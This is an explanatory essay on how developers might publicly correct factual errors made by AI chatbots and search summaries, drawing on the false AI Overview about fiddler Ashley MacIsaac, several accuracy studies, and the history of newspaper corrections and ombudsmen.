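# Institutions for publicly correcting AI systems' factual errors

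## What does it mean to correct an AI system's error in public?

Public correction means stating openly that an earlier claim was false and saying what is true. News organisations have built institutions for this: corrections columns, ombudsmen who examine complaints and publish findings, and press councils that rule on complaints from outside the newsroom. AI chatbots and AI-written search summaries now answer many of the questions people used to take to a newspaper or a page of search results. Their developers, meaning the companies that train these systems or offer them to the public, have few equivalent institutions for correcting errors publicly.

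In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax in Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac and confronted him with a Google summary that falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. The summary was an AI Overview, which Google generates with AI and shows above its search results. It listed convictions for sexual assault and internet luring, and said he was on Canada's national sex offender registry. MacIsaac later learned that the material came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025).

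It is unclear who should have publicly corrected the false accusation of sexual assault against the musician. The articles about the other man were presumably accurate, so their publishers had nothing to correct. The First Nation apologised in an online post and acknowledged that it had acted on incorrect information, but it had only read the summary, which Google's software had written. A Google spokesperson answered in general terms that when its features misread web content, the company uses the examples "to improve our systems", according to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026).

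The false summary has since stopped appearing. It is unclear whether Google apologised. MacIsaac said in December that it had, but his lawsuit, filed in February 2026 for at least $1.5 million, alleged that it had offered neither an apology nor a retraction (Search Engine Journal, *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*). *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reported that he ended the suit on 29 July. Anyone else who read the summary while it was up may still believe it, unless they followed the news coverage.

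### Errors, corrections and silent fixes

A factual error is a false statement that someone can check against evidence. Anyone can look up how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, but whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator is mostly a matter of judgement. A writer arguing either side may still get facts wrong. Journalists put both questions to chatbots for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Corrections deal with factual errors. Complaints about slant or tone need some other treatment, and an institution that mixes the two will spend much of its time on arguments it can't settle.

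A public correction identifies a particular earlier claim as wrong and gives the correct information in a place where people other than the complainant can find it. A silent fix stops an error from recurring without telling anyone that it occurred. On the public evidence, Google's handling of the MacIsaac summary looks like a silent fix plus a general comment to reporters. A private apology to MacIsaac, if he got one, wouldn't make it a public correction.

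Two other remedies come from journalism. A retraction withdraws a whole claim or story, while an ordinary correction fixes a detail. MacIsaac would have wanted a retraction, since nothing in the description of him was salvageable. A right of reply gives the person concerned space to answer in their own words, whether or not the publisher admits a mistake. The reply doesn't settle whether the original claim was true, and it is unclear where a reply to an AI Overview would appear.

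### Five jobs

Correcting institutions come in many forms, but between them they have five jobs to do:

1. Receive complaints. A person who spots an error needs somewhere to report it and some prospect of an answer.
2. Decide what is true. Someone has to look at the evidence, preferably someone other than whoever made the mistake.
3. Repair the error, so that the next reader doesn't meet it.
4. Tell those who were misled. Repair does nothing for people who have already read the false version and acted on it.
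5. Learn from the pattern. Ten complaints about confusion between people with the same surname point to a fault that no single repair will cure.

A company can do one of these jobs and skip the rest. In the summer of 2026, the American broadcaster NPR showed several companies questions that their AI search summaries had got wrong. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Microsoft's search engine Bing then stopped producing a summary for those questions, Google said it had already updated some of its responses, and the search company DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag answers and fixes them "continuously". These steps do the third job and some of the first. NPR doesn't mention any company notifying people who had read the earlier summaries. Removing a summary also doesn't correct it, because no true statement takes its place.

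### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that its developer trains on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, the software uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

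Whatever a model can reproduce about the Pope depends on a great many numbers in its weights that also serve other purposes, so there is no single sentence about him that an editor could amend. An answer that comes from the weights alone can be no more recent than the training text. It may also be a guess. The EBU study cites research from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that attributes such guesses to training and testing methods that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

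Most popular chatbots can also use retrieval, which means looking up documents, often by web search, while writing an answer. The software adds passages from the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model predicts an answer from the combined text. Retrieval supplies newer information and links the reader can check, but it also introduces new kinds of error. The search may return pages about the wrong person, as in MacIsaac's case, or an outdated page, as when Microsoft's Copilot announced a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford based on a BBC article from 2006. The answer may also misstate what a correct page says. Google's Gemini cited a White House document for the claim that American tariffs fell on "fentanyl-related items", when the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

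The oddest example in the EBU study is Copilot's answer to "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply. The first statement plausibly came from the model's weights and the second from a retrieved page, though only Microsoft could confirm this.

Outsiders can sometimes change an AI system's answer by publishing accurate information for it to retrieve, though changing the model's weights is a separate and harder problem. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested this since February 2026 by questioning ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before and again after it publishes a fact check. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Every model that had identified a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real got it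 right once the fact check was online. Two Gemini models continued to treat a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then answered incorrectly that he was not the mayor. Google and OpenAI both objected that Full Fact had tested through a channel meant for software developers, which is not how most people use their products. This objection matters more for estimating how common the errors are than for judging whether a published fact check reliably corrects them.

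### Why an answer is not an article

Unlike a newspaper, which prints one text for all its readers, a chatbot composes a new answer each time, even to a question it has answered before. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate throughout, but some presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases a model answered the same question inconsistently. Such inconsistency makes complaints hard to investigate, because an error may be absent when the developer checks and return the following week.

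Most chatbot answers also have a single reader, who asked because they didn't know. Thousands of people see a mistake in a newspaper, including some who witnessed the events, and one of them writes in. One ChatGPT answer said that Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after the exoneration of Peter Sullivan, a British man whose conviction a court quashed after 38 years. The new investigation had actually begun while his appeal was still under way. A BBC journalist who reviewed the answer for the EBU study called it unfair to the police and thought it would lead to an editorial complaint. It no doubt would have if the BBC had broadcast it, but the police would never have found out about it in a private chat. AI Overviews fall in between because many people type the same search, which is how MacIsaac learned of the error about him.

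An online newspaper can add a correction to the faulty article, where anyone who returns to the page will see it, but a chatbot's answer survives in one user's chat history or in a screenshot, with no public text to amend. Google describes AI Overviews as "dynamic and frequently changing", as Search Engine Journal notes. A developer that wanted to correct an error in public would therefore have to attach the correction to the claim, by announcing that its system has been stating it and that it is false. The natural unit of correction is an error class, a group of false answers that share a cause or a false claim and are treated as one case. The volume of AI output is another reason to group errors this way.

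### How often AI systems get facts wrong

In October 2025, the EBU and the BBC published the largest study by journalists to date. In late May and early June of that year, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

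That widely cited figure covers more than factual errors. Its largest component was sourcing, with significant problems in 31% of answers, which gave no source, gave one that couldn't be verified, or linked to a page that didn't support the claim. A true statement with a bad link therefore counts against the system. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20% of answers. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, about double the rate of the next worst system, almost entirely because of its sourcing. The rate of significant accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four systems.

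The errors are real, but even the 20% figure is a poor estimate for questions about cooking or geometry. The test questions were about current news, and some concerned fast-moving stories. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about the number of World Cup hosts. The prompts also asked each system to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the graders worked for those broadcasters, which have an interest in how AI companies treat their work.

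The study is also old, and is best read as a baseline. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o and the Gemini answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both developers have since replaced those models. Quality was already improving. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The EBU (2025) said at publication that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, alongside a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

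Factual errors were still common in a newer test. In *Introducing NewsBench* (2026), Forum AI reports that about 30% of answers in its own news test contained at least one verifiable factual error. The company used AI judges, calibrated until they agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time, and counted small errors such as a wrong date. A stricter count finds more errors, so this result isn't evidence that chatbots have got worse since 2025.

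NPR's results look much better. For a test published in August 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or actors aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one based on the premise that the story was true, such as a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the premise or the sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time.

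NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which it judged more leniently. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, but the chatbots still failed less often. AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them, though Google's summaries debunked most of the stories while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google disputed the method, calling the questions "rare" and saying that many of the failed responses gave useful context.

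The broadcasters' 2025 figure (45% with significant issues) and NPR's 2026 figure (roughly 25% failing) measure different things, so they don't show that errors have nearly halved. The broadcasters checked answers to ordinary news questions for any serious problem. NPR checked only whether a system caught one known lie. An answer that exposed the monastery story but misdated the attack and cited an irrelevant page would pass NPR's test and fail the broadcasters'.

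NPR's questions were also unusual because NewsGuard had already written a fact check on each story. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools do worse when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, and that fact-checking articles in the training data may help them greatly. War propaganda attracts professional fact-checkers, but no fact check existed for a false claim about a fiddler in Nova Scotia, which came to light because a concert organiser believed it.

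## How do newspapers correct their errors, and what do the corrections achieve?

If a newspaper had printed the false claim about Ashley MacIsaac, its editors would have known roughly what to do, because newspapers have had a routine for corrections since the 1970s. In 1972, A.M. Rosenthal and The New York Times began printing corrections in one fixed place, on page 2, and many other papers copied the idea, according to Gateway Journalism Review's *Monumental muckups memorialized*. The Washington Post later had to correct its obituary of Rosenthal, which had called the Times publisher Arthur Ochs Sulzberger "late" when he was alive.

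A fixed corrections column lets any reader find out what the paper got wrong, not just those who complained. Papers also tend to publish more corrections once they ask for complaints. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, according to a 2007 column by Jack Shafer in Slate. Clark Hoyt, then the paper's public editor, was alarmed that it had corrected 269 misspelled names by early August 2007. Shafer thought the number reflected rigour, since the Times now solicited complaints by email and through a toll-free line.

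After NPR adopted a tougher corrections policy in 2008, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the two years before, Scott Maier wrote in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. NPR's error rate can't have risen that much in a month, so the number of corrections depends heavily on how hard an organisation looks for errors. A paper that publishes very few corrections may not be looking for errors.

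### From complaint to notice

Newspapers write their own rules, but the large American and British papers follow much the same steps.

The correction process starts with a report of an error. The New York Times' *Corrections* page has invited readers to email or telephone about errors. Greg Brock, who oversaw the paper's corrections, described in Nieman Reports a bride who wrote just after seven on the Sunday morning of her wedding because the Times had misspelled the groom's surname. Her father wrote that afternoon because the announcement had also called him her "late father". Virginia Media (2023), an American newspaper group, also requires reporters who notice an error in their own or someone else's published work to tell the author or an editor as soon as possible.

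Someone then decides whether the complaint is right and how much it matters. At the Times this was Brock's job. At The Guardian it falls largely to the readers' editor, the paper's ombudsman, though editorial teams often handle smaller matters themselves. Paul Chadwick, a former holder of the post, listed six considerations for a formal correction, which iMediaEthics' *What gets a correction?* reproduces:

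- how serious the potential harm is
- what follows if readers misunderstand the item
- how urgent the matter is and how much time has passed
- how prominent the item was when it first appeared
- whether there are legal considerations
- how much the paper's reputation would suffer if it left the item alone

An error that many people have noticed threatens a newspaper's reputation more than one nobody has spotted, although the unnoticed error may mislead more readers.

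Newspapers call a notice a correction when it fixes a factual error. The Associated Press, the American news agency, tells its journalists to label every correction as one and to avoid euphemisms such as "recasts" or "minor edits", according to the Concord Monitor (2025). The Times applies the same rule to errors caught seconds after publication, because "there is no five-second rule", so silently fixing a factual error breaks its policy even if hardly anyone saw the mistake.

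A clarification is for wording that is accurate but leaves a wrong impression, though in practice the boundary between clarifications and corrections is vague. In a 2013 memo, the Washington Post's editors told staff that clarifications should be rare and that only the paper's top editors could approve them. Poynter (2013), the website of an American journalism institute, pointed out that the editors hadn't explained how a clarification differs from a correction. The readers' editor's office at the Guardian told iMediaEthics that it judged each case on its circumstances. Newsrooms can therefore label an error a clarification when it deserves a correction. ABC News first described its amended report about Donald Trump and Michael Flynn as a clarification, and was criticized further for doing so.

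Some failures don't involve a wrong fact, such as when a reporter doesn't ask an accused person for a response. Philip Corbett, the standards editor at the New York Times, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the paper would typically handle such cases with an editor's note, a longer statement about what went wrong. One such note explained why the Times had decided that a 2020 opinion article by Senator Tom Cotton fell short of its standards. That note took two days to appear, and others have taken months. After the gravest failures, some newsrooms publish a full account of how the story got into print. Nieman Lab's *How do newsrooms talk to readers when they've really screwed up?* (2022) praises accounts that set out the newsroom's standards and show where it failed to meet them.

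The Post told staff in its memo to state exactly what was wrong in a correction, although many journalists believe a correction shouldn't repeat the error. The Times amends the online text and adds a note at the bottom of the article. The Guardian runs a corrections column six days a week, adds footnotes to articles for smaller errors, and usually fixes typos without a note if they don't change the meaning. Poynter's own policy (2016) went further. Its staff state in each notice how they learned of the error and when they corrected it, and they repost any article with a major correction on the social media accounts where it first appeared.

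Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University found that only 30% of the published newspaper corrections they examined indicated when the error happened, according to The Wilson Quarterly. Very few included an explanation of how it happened, and virtually none included any step to prevent another. Readers therefore can't tell from the corrections whether newspapers learn from their mistakes, though they may well do so in private.

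Newspapers need a separate rule for correcting old articles. CJR noted that editors rarely got requests to correct decades-old stories until search engines reached the papers' archives. After the Times opened an archive going back to 1851, Brock soon got daily requests to amend it. When a reader found seven misspellings of Pervez Musharraf's name since 2002, the paper applied what Brock called an arbitrary statute of limitations and did not correct them. It also refused to update wedding announcements after a divorce, because the announcements had been accurate at the time.

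The Times had reported that a man faced a bank robbery charge in 1987. He had a better case, because prosecutors had dropped the charge and he couldn't get a job. This article had also been accurate when it appeared, but the Times will attach a note to such a story if the charge was a felony and the person supplies official documents. It occasionally corrects much older stories too. In March 2014 it corrected two misspellings in a story from January 1853, which the Canadian blog Contrarian noted approvingly in *Proof that it's never to late to correct a factual error* (2014).

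Critics have long complained that newspapers are best at correcting trivial errors. In August 2012 the Times's departing public editor, Arthur Brisbane, called its corrections desk "a powerful engine of accountability". The media historian W. Joseph Campbell (2012) scoffed at the phrase, because the paper had ignored repeated requests to correct an error about the circumstances of the "napalm girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. A mistaken account of a famous event may be harder to establish than a misspelled name, and admitting it may embarrass more people.

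### How many errors get corrected

To estimate what share of its errors a newspaper corrects, someone has to find the errors independently. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Maier, of the University of Oregon, sent each of 4,800 articles from 14 American newspapers to one of the article's sources, with a questionnaire about errors. About 68% of the sources replied.

*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012), which compares the American results with later European ones, reports that sources in the American study found at least one factual error, such as a wrong name, number or date, in 48% of the stories. The higher figure that people often quote from the study, 61% in the table that Stray reproduces, also includes "subjective" errors such as sensationalism or missing context, which are mostly complaints about judgement. The most common factual errors were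 misquotations, in 21% of stories, and inaccurate headlines, in 15%. The sources rated the factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

Maier then checked whether the papers had corrected the flawed stories. This second study, which he presented in 2007, covered ten newspapers and counted only factual errors.

| Stage of the 2007 study | Number |
|---|---|
| Stories sent to a source for checking | 3,600 |
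| Questionnaires returned | about 2,500 |
| Stories with at least one factual error | 1,220 |
| Flawed stories whose source told the newspaper | 130 |
| Corrections published after those reports | 4 |
| Corrections published in all | 23 |

The papers corrected just under 2% of the stories their sources had found wrong, and no paper corrected more than 4.2%. Editors can't correct errors they don't know about, but that doesn't fully explain the low rate. The papers corrected only about 3% of the 130 stories that had been reported to them as wrong, barely more than the rate for stories that nobody in the survey had reported.

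Maier relied on sources to judge what was true, and sources can be wrong. Someone who claims to have been misquoted may regret the remark or remember it badly. In *Newspaper Errors*, William Tillinghast put sources' complaints to the reporters, who disputed most of them. He concluded that many supposed errors were differences of opinion. Some of the 126 reports that led to no correction may therefore have been mistaken or too trivial to print.

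Mistaken sources probably don't explain the low correction rate, though. Even if the sources were wrong about half of the 1,220 stories, the papers would still have corrected fewer than 4% of the rest. In a small 2009 study that didn't depend on sources, researchers in Ireland checked 54 newspaper items and found no error in only 25 of them, which puts the share with errors close to the American figure.

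Colin Porlezza, Maier and Stephan Russ-Mohl repeated the accuracy survey in 2008 with 1,000 articles from five Swiss newspapers and 1,000 from five Italian ones. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of the stories, but rated the errors slightly less serious than American sources had. In Italy the figure was 52%, but only 15% of the sources replied, too few to support a firm conclusion. Unlike Maier's US study, this one didn't trace corrections, and neither country's newspapers had corrections columns.

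All of this describes print newspapers before 2010, and online publishing has since made it much easier to amend a story. In the year to March 2015, the Guardian received nearly 30,000 complaints and published 2,604 corrections, according to iMediaEthics' *30,000 complaints to Guardian in 12 months, 2,604 corrections*. About two and a half years later, it was publishing about 3,500 corrections a year across print and online. Those totals are far higher than Maier saw at any of his ten papers, but we can't calculate a correction rate from them, because many of the complaints weren't about facts and nobody knows how many errors the Guardian printed. Chris Elliott, its readers' editor at the time, warned that the number of published corrections wasn't an accurate guide to the number of errors.

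### Why so few people complain

In his first accuracy survey, at the Raleigh News & Observer in North Carolina, Maier heard from 262 sources who had found mistakes in stories about matters they knew first-hand. Only 1% had contacted the paper, according to WNYC Studios. In the later studies, about one in ten had. Many of those who hadn't thought the error was too small to bother with. Others didn't know whom to contact, or expected that nobody would listen and that a correction wouldn't undo much. A few feared that the paper would retaliate in its coverage.

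In 2009 The Washington Post's ombudsman, Andy Alexander, found hundreds of correction requests that nobody had dealt with, some dating back to 2004. He concluded that reporters and editors could ignore a request with little consequence. The Post then called in 30 editors and staff for what it called remedial training and cleared much of the backlog. Even so, most American editors and reporters told researchers that a correction "always" follows an error the paper has detected.

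Individual journalists also have reasons to keep quiet about their errors. The American Press Institute describes newsrooms where reporters avoid public corrections because they are ashamed of their mistakes or afraid of discipline. Porlezza and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating, although everyone would do better if all cooperated. A reporter who admits every error looks careless beside a colleague who admits none. If editors hold corrections against the people who request them, reporters will request fewer corrections without making fewer mistakes.

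### What a correction does to belief

Most people who read a false story probably never see the correction. Craig Silverman, a Canadian journalist who spent years collecting newspaper corrections, told the American Press Institute that people aren't seeing the corrections they need, partly because newsrooms haven't fully carried their corrections practice over to the web. A note at the foot of an article reaches only readers who come back to it. The technology to notify readers directly already exists. The Guardian has sent a correction to readers' phones, but it was for an earlier phone alert. *Guardian app hasn't started notifying users of corrections to pieces* describes the disappointment of the charity Full Fact, which had hoped the Guardian was starting to notify people about corrected articles.

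A correction can have a large effect on the beliefs of people who do see it. *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), a report by News Co/Lab, a journalism project at Arizona State University, describes the best experiment on newspapers' own errors. News Co/Lab ran it with a team led by Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. They surveyed 2,862 Americans, who scrolled through an imitation Twitter feed that included a post from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) about a Canadian who had become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. The post was based on a real man's claims, which the CBC and The New York Times had both reported in stories they later retracted.

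The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see a second post in which the CBC retracted the story, an outsider's post questioning it, both, or neither. Among those who saw neither, 63% still rated the claim somewhat or very accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw only the outsider's post and 19% of those who saw only the CBC's retraction.

The gap between 53% and 19% suggests that a publisher can repair its own error far better than a critic can. Part of the gap comes from the wording. In its retraction, the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the critic only asked why anyone had trusted such a source. Critics outside a newsroom often lack the evidence to say more than that. People who saw both posts ended up less well informed than those who saw only the retraction. The researchers suspect that the critic's vaguer message weakened the CBC's plain one.

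Even so, nearly a fifth of those who had just read the retraction thought the story was at least somewhat accurate. In a related problem, which psychologists call the continued influence effect, a retracted claim keeps influencing people's judgement even when they remember and accept the retraction. A concert organiser might accept that Google confused MacIsaac with another man and still feel uneasy about booking him. The usual explanation is that a denial alone doesn't tell people what happened instead, so they fill the gap with the old claim.

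News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) reviews 20 journal articles and concludes that a correction works better if it comes quickly, cites a credible source and offers a strong alternative explanation. By that standard, "the convictions belong to another man with the same surname" is a stronger correction than "he is not a sex offender".

The review also recommended mentioning the false claim as little as possible, which conflicts with the Post's practice of stating exactly what was wrong. The Post's practice is better. One of the review's concerns was that a correction could drive committed partisans deeper into a false belief, but Nyhan's team surveyed the research four years later and described such backfiring as extremely rare. A 2018 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy likewise found that corrections generally reduce belief in false claims.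 A notice that doesn't identify the error also can't help a reader who remembers the false claim but not where it came from.

### Does admitting an error build trust?

Journalists often say that correcting errors makes a newspaper more credible. According to the Post's corrections policy, "confessing error enhances our credibility with readers". The European Journalism Observatory cites studies in which American newspaper readers said they appreciated corrections and saw them as a way for a paper to regain credibility. In Sweden, Michael Karlsson, Christer Clerwall and Lars Nord reported in 2017 that people view an error somewhat more favourably if the publisher corrects it.

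These findings are mostly about what people think of corrections in general. When the same Swedish researchers ran an experiment in 2014, participants trusted a story with a correction no more than one without. That correction was about the cost of a water park, so perhaps there was little at stake. The subject of the CBC experiment was serious, and the retraction lowered participants' trust in the CBC by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, while raising the accuracy of their beliefs by 0.86 points on another four-point scale. Trust fell most among people who trusted the news media most to begin with.

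So the common claim is wrong, at least over the few minutes such an experiment lasts. But the loss of trust is small, and it isn't obvious that a newspaper should want to avoid it. Someone who learns that the CBC ran a false story about an ISIS executioner has good reason to trust the broadcaster slightly less. The control group trusted it more because nobody had told them about the mistake.

A defender of the old view could reply that a retraction should be compared with an error that comes out anyway. The experiment tests this only partly, and its results give the defender little support. The outsider's post alone lowered trust in the CBC by 0.06 points, while the post and a retraction together lowered it by 0.14 to 0.17. But most people who saw only the post still believed the story, so they didn't think the CBC had made an error. Nobody in the experiment saw an outsider prove the story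 false while the CBC stayed silent, which is the situation editors fear. The experiment also can't show how years of prompt corrections affect a paper's reputation with its regular readers, because it tested a single retraction from a broadcaster that most Americans barely know.

Other research suggests that almost any corrective message reduces trust. A study described by PsyPost found that readers also distrust journalists who debunk other people's false claims. But even without a correction, errors reduce trust among people who recognise them. In Maier's American survey, sources who found more factual errors in a story rated both the story and the newspaper as less credible. Staying silent therefore protects a newspaper's reputation only among readers who don't know the truth.

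Newspapers therefore have a weak incentive to correct their errors, since readers get most of the benefit and the paper bears the burden. An editor who corrects errors only to win trust may reasonably stop after seeing these results. The better reason to correct errors, whether or not readers are grateful, is that they would otherwise go on believing something false.

### When the error comes from an AI tool

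Newsrooms now have to apply these rules to mistakes made by software. In 2026 The New York Times published a quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, that was really an AI-generated summary of his views, according to *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the British trade publication Press Gazette. The ordinary rules cover this case because a false quotation is a factual error, and misquotation was already the most common factual error in Maier's survey, long before chatbots. The paper is as responsible for the quotation as it would be if a reporter had misheard the interview, so Poilievre knows where to complain.

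Other cases on the list fit less well because the fault lay in how the article was produced, not necessarily in what it said. The Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles after learning that their writer had used ChatGPT during editing, against the site's policy. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an article by an academic who admitted using AI to write it. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by an author who didn't exist, and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match.

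Removing an article is much blunter than correcting it, and how much it helps readers depends on the explanation. Crikey published an article explaining why it had made a retraction. The Guardian said only that it had taken down an article "for editorial reasons", so readers who remember the piece can't tell which parts, if any, were false.

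## Can an ombudsman paid by a news organisation judge it independently?

A newsroom that takes down an article also decides how fully to explain the removal to readers. Some news organisations let an ombudsman, or public editor, investigate such decisions. The organisation pays the ombudsman, so readers have some reason to doubt the findings. But many ombudsmen have criticised their employers harshly and kept their jobs, helped by contracts that made them hard to dismiss. Even with these contracts, employers can ignore the criticism, and several have abolished the post.

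A news organisation might want an ombudsman because people who work together tend to agree. The *ONO Handbook Revised Edition* (Organization of News Ombuds and Standards Editors, 2020) calls this groupthink, the belief inside a newsroom that whatever happens there must be for the best.

### Reading, asking and publishing

An ombudsman's work starts with complaints. Margaret Sullivan, public editor of The New York Times from 2012 to 2016, estimated that about 500 came in each week (Robinson, 2017, *The Public Editor's Club at The New York Times*). She told Poynter (2021) that some came from people who had already asked the paper for a correction and not received one. Daniel Okrent, the first public editor, could sometimes settle a complaint with one phone call because the reporter had a tape of the interview. Other complaints arrived as 200-page binders from companies and universities that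 could afford crisis-management firms.

If a complaint looks serious, the ombudsman questions the journalists involved, much as a reporter would. Clark Hoyt, another of the Times's public editors, usually wrote his column on a Thursday and showed it on Friday to everyone he had written about or quoted. The phone calls that followed led him to correct a couple of errors and sometimes to change his wording, but he said they never changed a basic judgement.

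The ombudsman then publishes the finding, and at most American papers the job ends there. An ombudsman usually can't rewrite an article, discipline a reporter or change the newsroom's policy. Sullivan still found that everyone cooperated with her, because she could tell readers if an editor refused to comment. The Guardian's readers' editor has a little more power. Under The Guardian's *Readers' editor terms of reference* (2009), the readers' editor decides, in consultation with the editor or managing editor, whether the paper should publish a correction, except where it might affect a legal case or a complaint to the press regulator.

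### Why American papers created the post and then closed it

In the 1960s A.H. Raskin of The New York Times urged newspapers to set up "Departments of Internal Criticism", because fewer and fewer cities had competing dailies. Barry Bingham, publisher of the Louisville Courier-Journal in Kentucky, took up the idea in July 1967 and borrowed the word "ombudsman" from Scandinavia, according to Nieman Lab's *From public to publics* (2021). He gave the job to John Herchenroeder, an assistant to the executive editor, who considered it an extension of what he had been doing for 25 years.

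*What do ombudsmen do?* (Tate, 1984) reports that Louisville's ombudsmen never wrote a column. The Washington Post appointed the country's second ombudsman in 1970 and was the first paper to publish its ombudsman's criticism. Ben Bradlee, the Post's executive editor, dismissed the objection that editors should do this job themselves, arguing that no editor can read everything that goes into the paper. By 1984, Tate counted 29 newspaper ombudsmen, 21 of whom wrote columns.

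The New York Times resisted appointing an ombudsman until 2003, when it discovered that its reporter Jayson Blair had made up details in several articles. Its two top editors resigned, and their successor, Bill Keller, accepted a recommendation to appoint a public editor. Six people held the post over the next 14 years.

Ombudsmen were never common, and they became rarer as newspapers lost money. About 30 remained among some 1,500 American dailies when *Tempting Targets* (Tilitz, 2008) described them as "under siege". By 2021 their international organisation listed only six American members, four of them in public media. LEO Weekly reported that even the Courier-Journal had replaced its public editor with a hotline and an email address.

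The Washington Post abolished its ombudsman position in 2013. Katharine Weymouth, the publisher, wrote that media writers, readers' letters and online comments would continue to hold the paper accountable, according to Poynter's *Washington Post's new ombud replacement 'sounds like a customer relations person'*. She replaced the ombudsman with a reader representative, a staff member whom the editorial page editor, Fred Hiatt, could remove at any time. A year later Hiatt gave a more financial reason, citing "difficult choices", according to Media Matters' *Washington Post Will Fill Vacant Reader Rep Role, But Not Revive Ombudsman* (2014). Patrick Pexton, the last ombudsman, had predicted the decision two weeks before he left. He expected cost and technology to play a part, but he also thought that a financially weaker paper was "even more sensitive to criticism", according to the American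 Journalism Review.

Times publisher Arthur Sulzberger Jr. abolished the post in May 2017. In a memo reproduced in Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is eliminating the position of public editor* (2017), he argued that the paper couldn't outsource its relationship with readers to one intermediary, and that people online had become a watchdog "more vigilant and forceful than one person could ever be". The Times would open most of its articles to comments, up from 10%, and a new Reader Center would help answer complaints. Sulzberger didn't mention saving money, but iMediaEthics' *No More Public Editor at NYTimes, Liz Spayd Out* pointed out that Sullivan and the Times's own news report both linked the decision to cost-cutting.

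### Can online critics do the same job?

Sulzberger was right that thousands of readers will notice more errors than one public editor, and sooner. But someone still has to find out whether a complaint is justified, and the news organisation often holds the evidence. A reader who suspects a misquotation can't listen to the reporter's tape. An outside journalist who calls the editor may not get a call back, whereas the public editor could wait outside the editor's office, as HuffPost put it. Edward Schumacher-Matos, then NPR's ombudsman, wrote that most editors and reporters seldom even read their online critics, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013).

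Most of the people who make this argument are current or former ombudsmen, who naturally think the job is worthwhile. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) later tried a version of the alternative, hiring four journalists to act as "public editors" of The New York Times, The Washington Post, CNN and MSNBC without asking the organisations. CJR's editor, Kyle Pope, told Poynter that the four organisations had mostly cooperated and that their top people had answered questions. But Sullivan doubted that outsiders could see the complaints coming in, and Hoyt noted that nothing obliged the organisations to respond. Jack Lessenberry, a former ombudsman at The Blade in Toledo, Ohio, still liked the idea because he thought it was probably better if the critic wasn't an employee.

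Which side is right depends on the error. Anyone can check a date or the spelling of a name, so for those errors the internet is probably an adequate replacement for an ombudsman. Misquotations are also common, and they are harder to check from outside the news organisation. A chatbot's answer is similarly hard for outsiders to check when only the developer knows which pages the software retrieved.

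### Protection from the employer

Five arrangements can protect an ombudsman from their employer: limits on who can dismiss them, a fixed term, guaranteed space to publish, a separate budget, and a right of appeal to someone outside the organisation.

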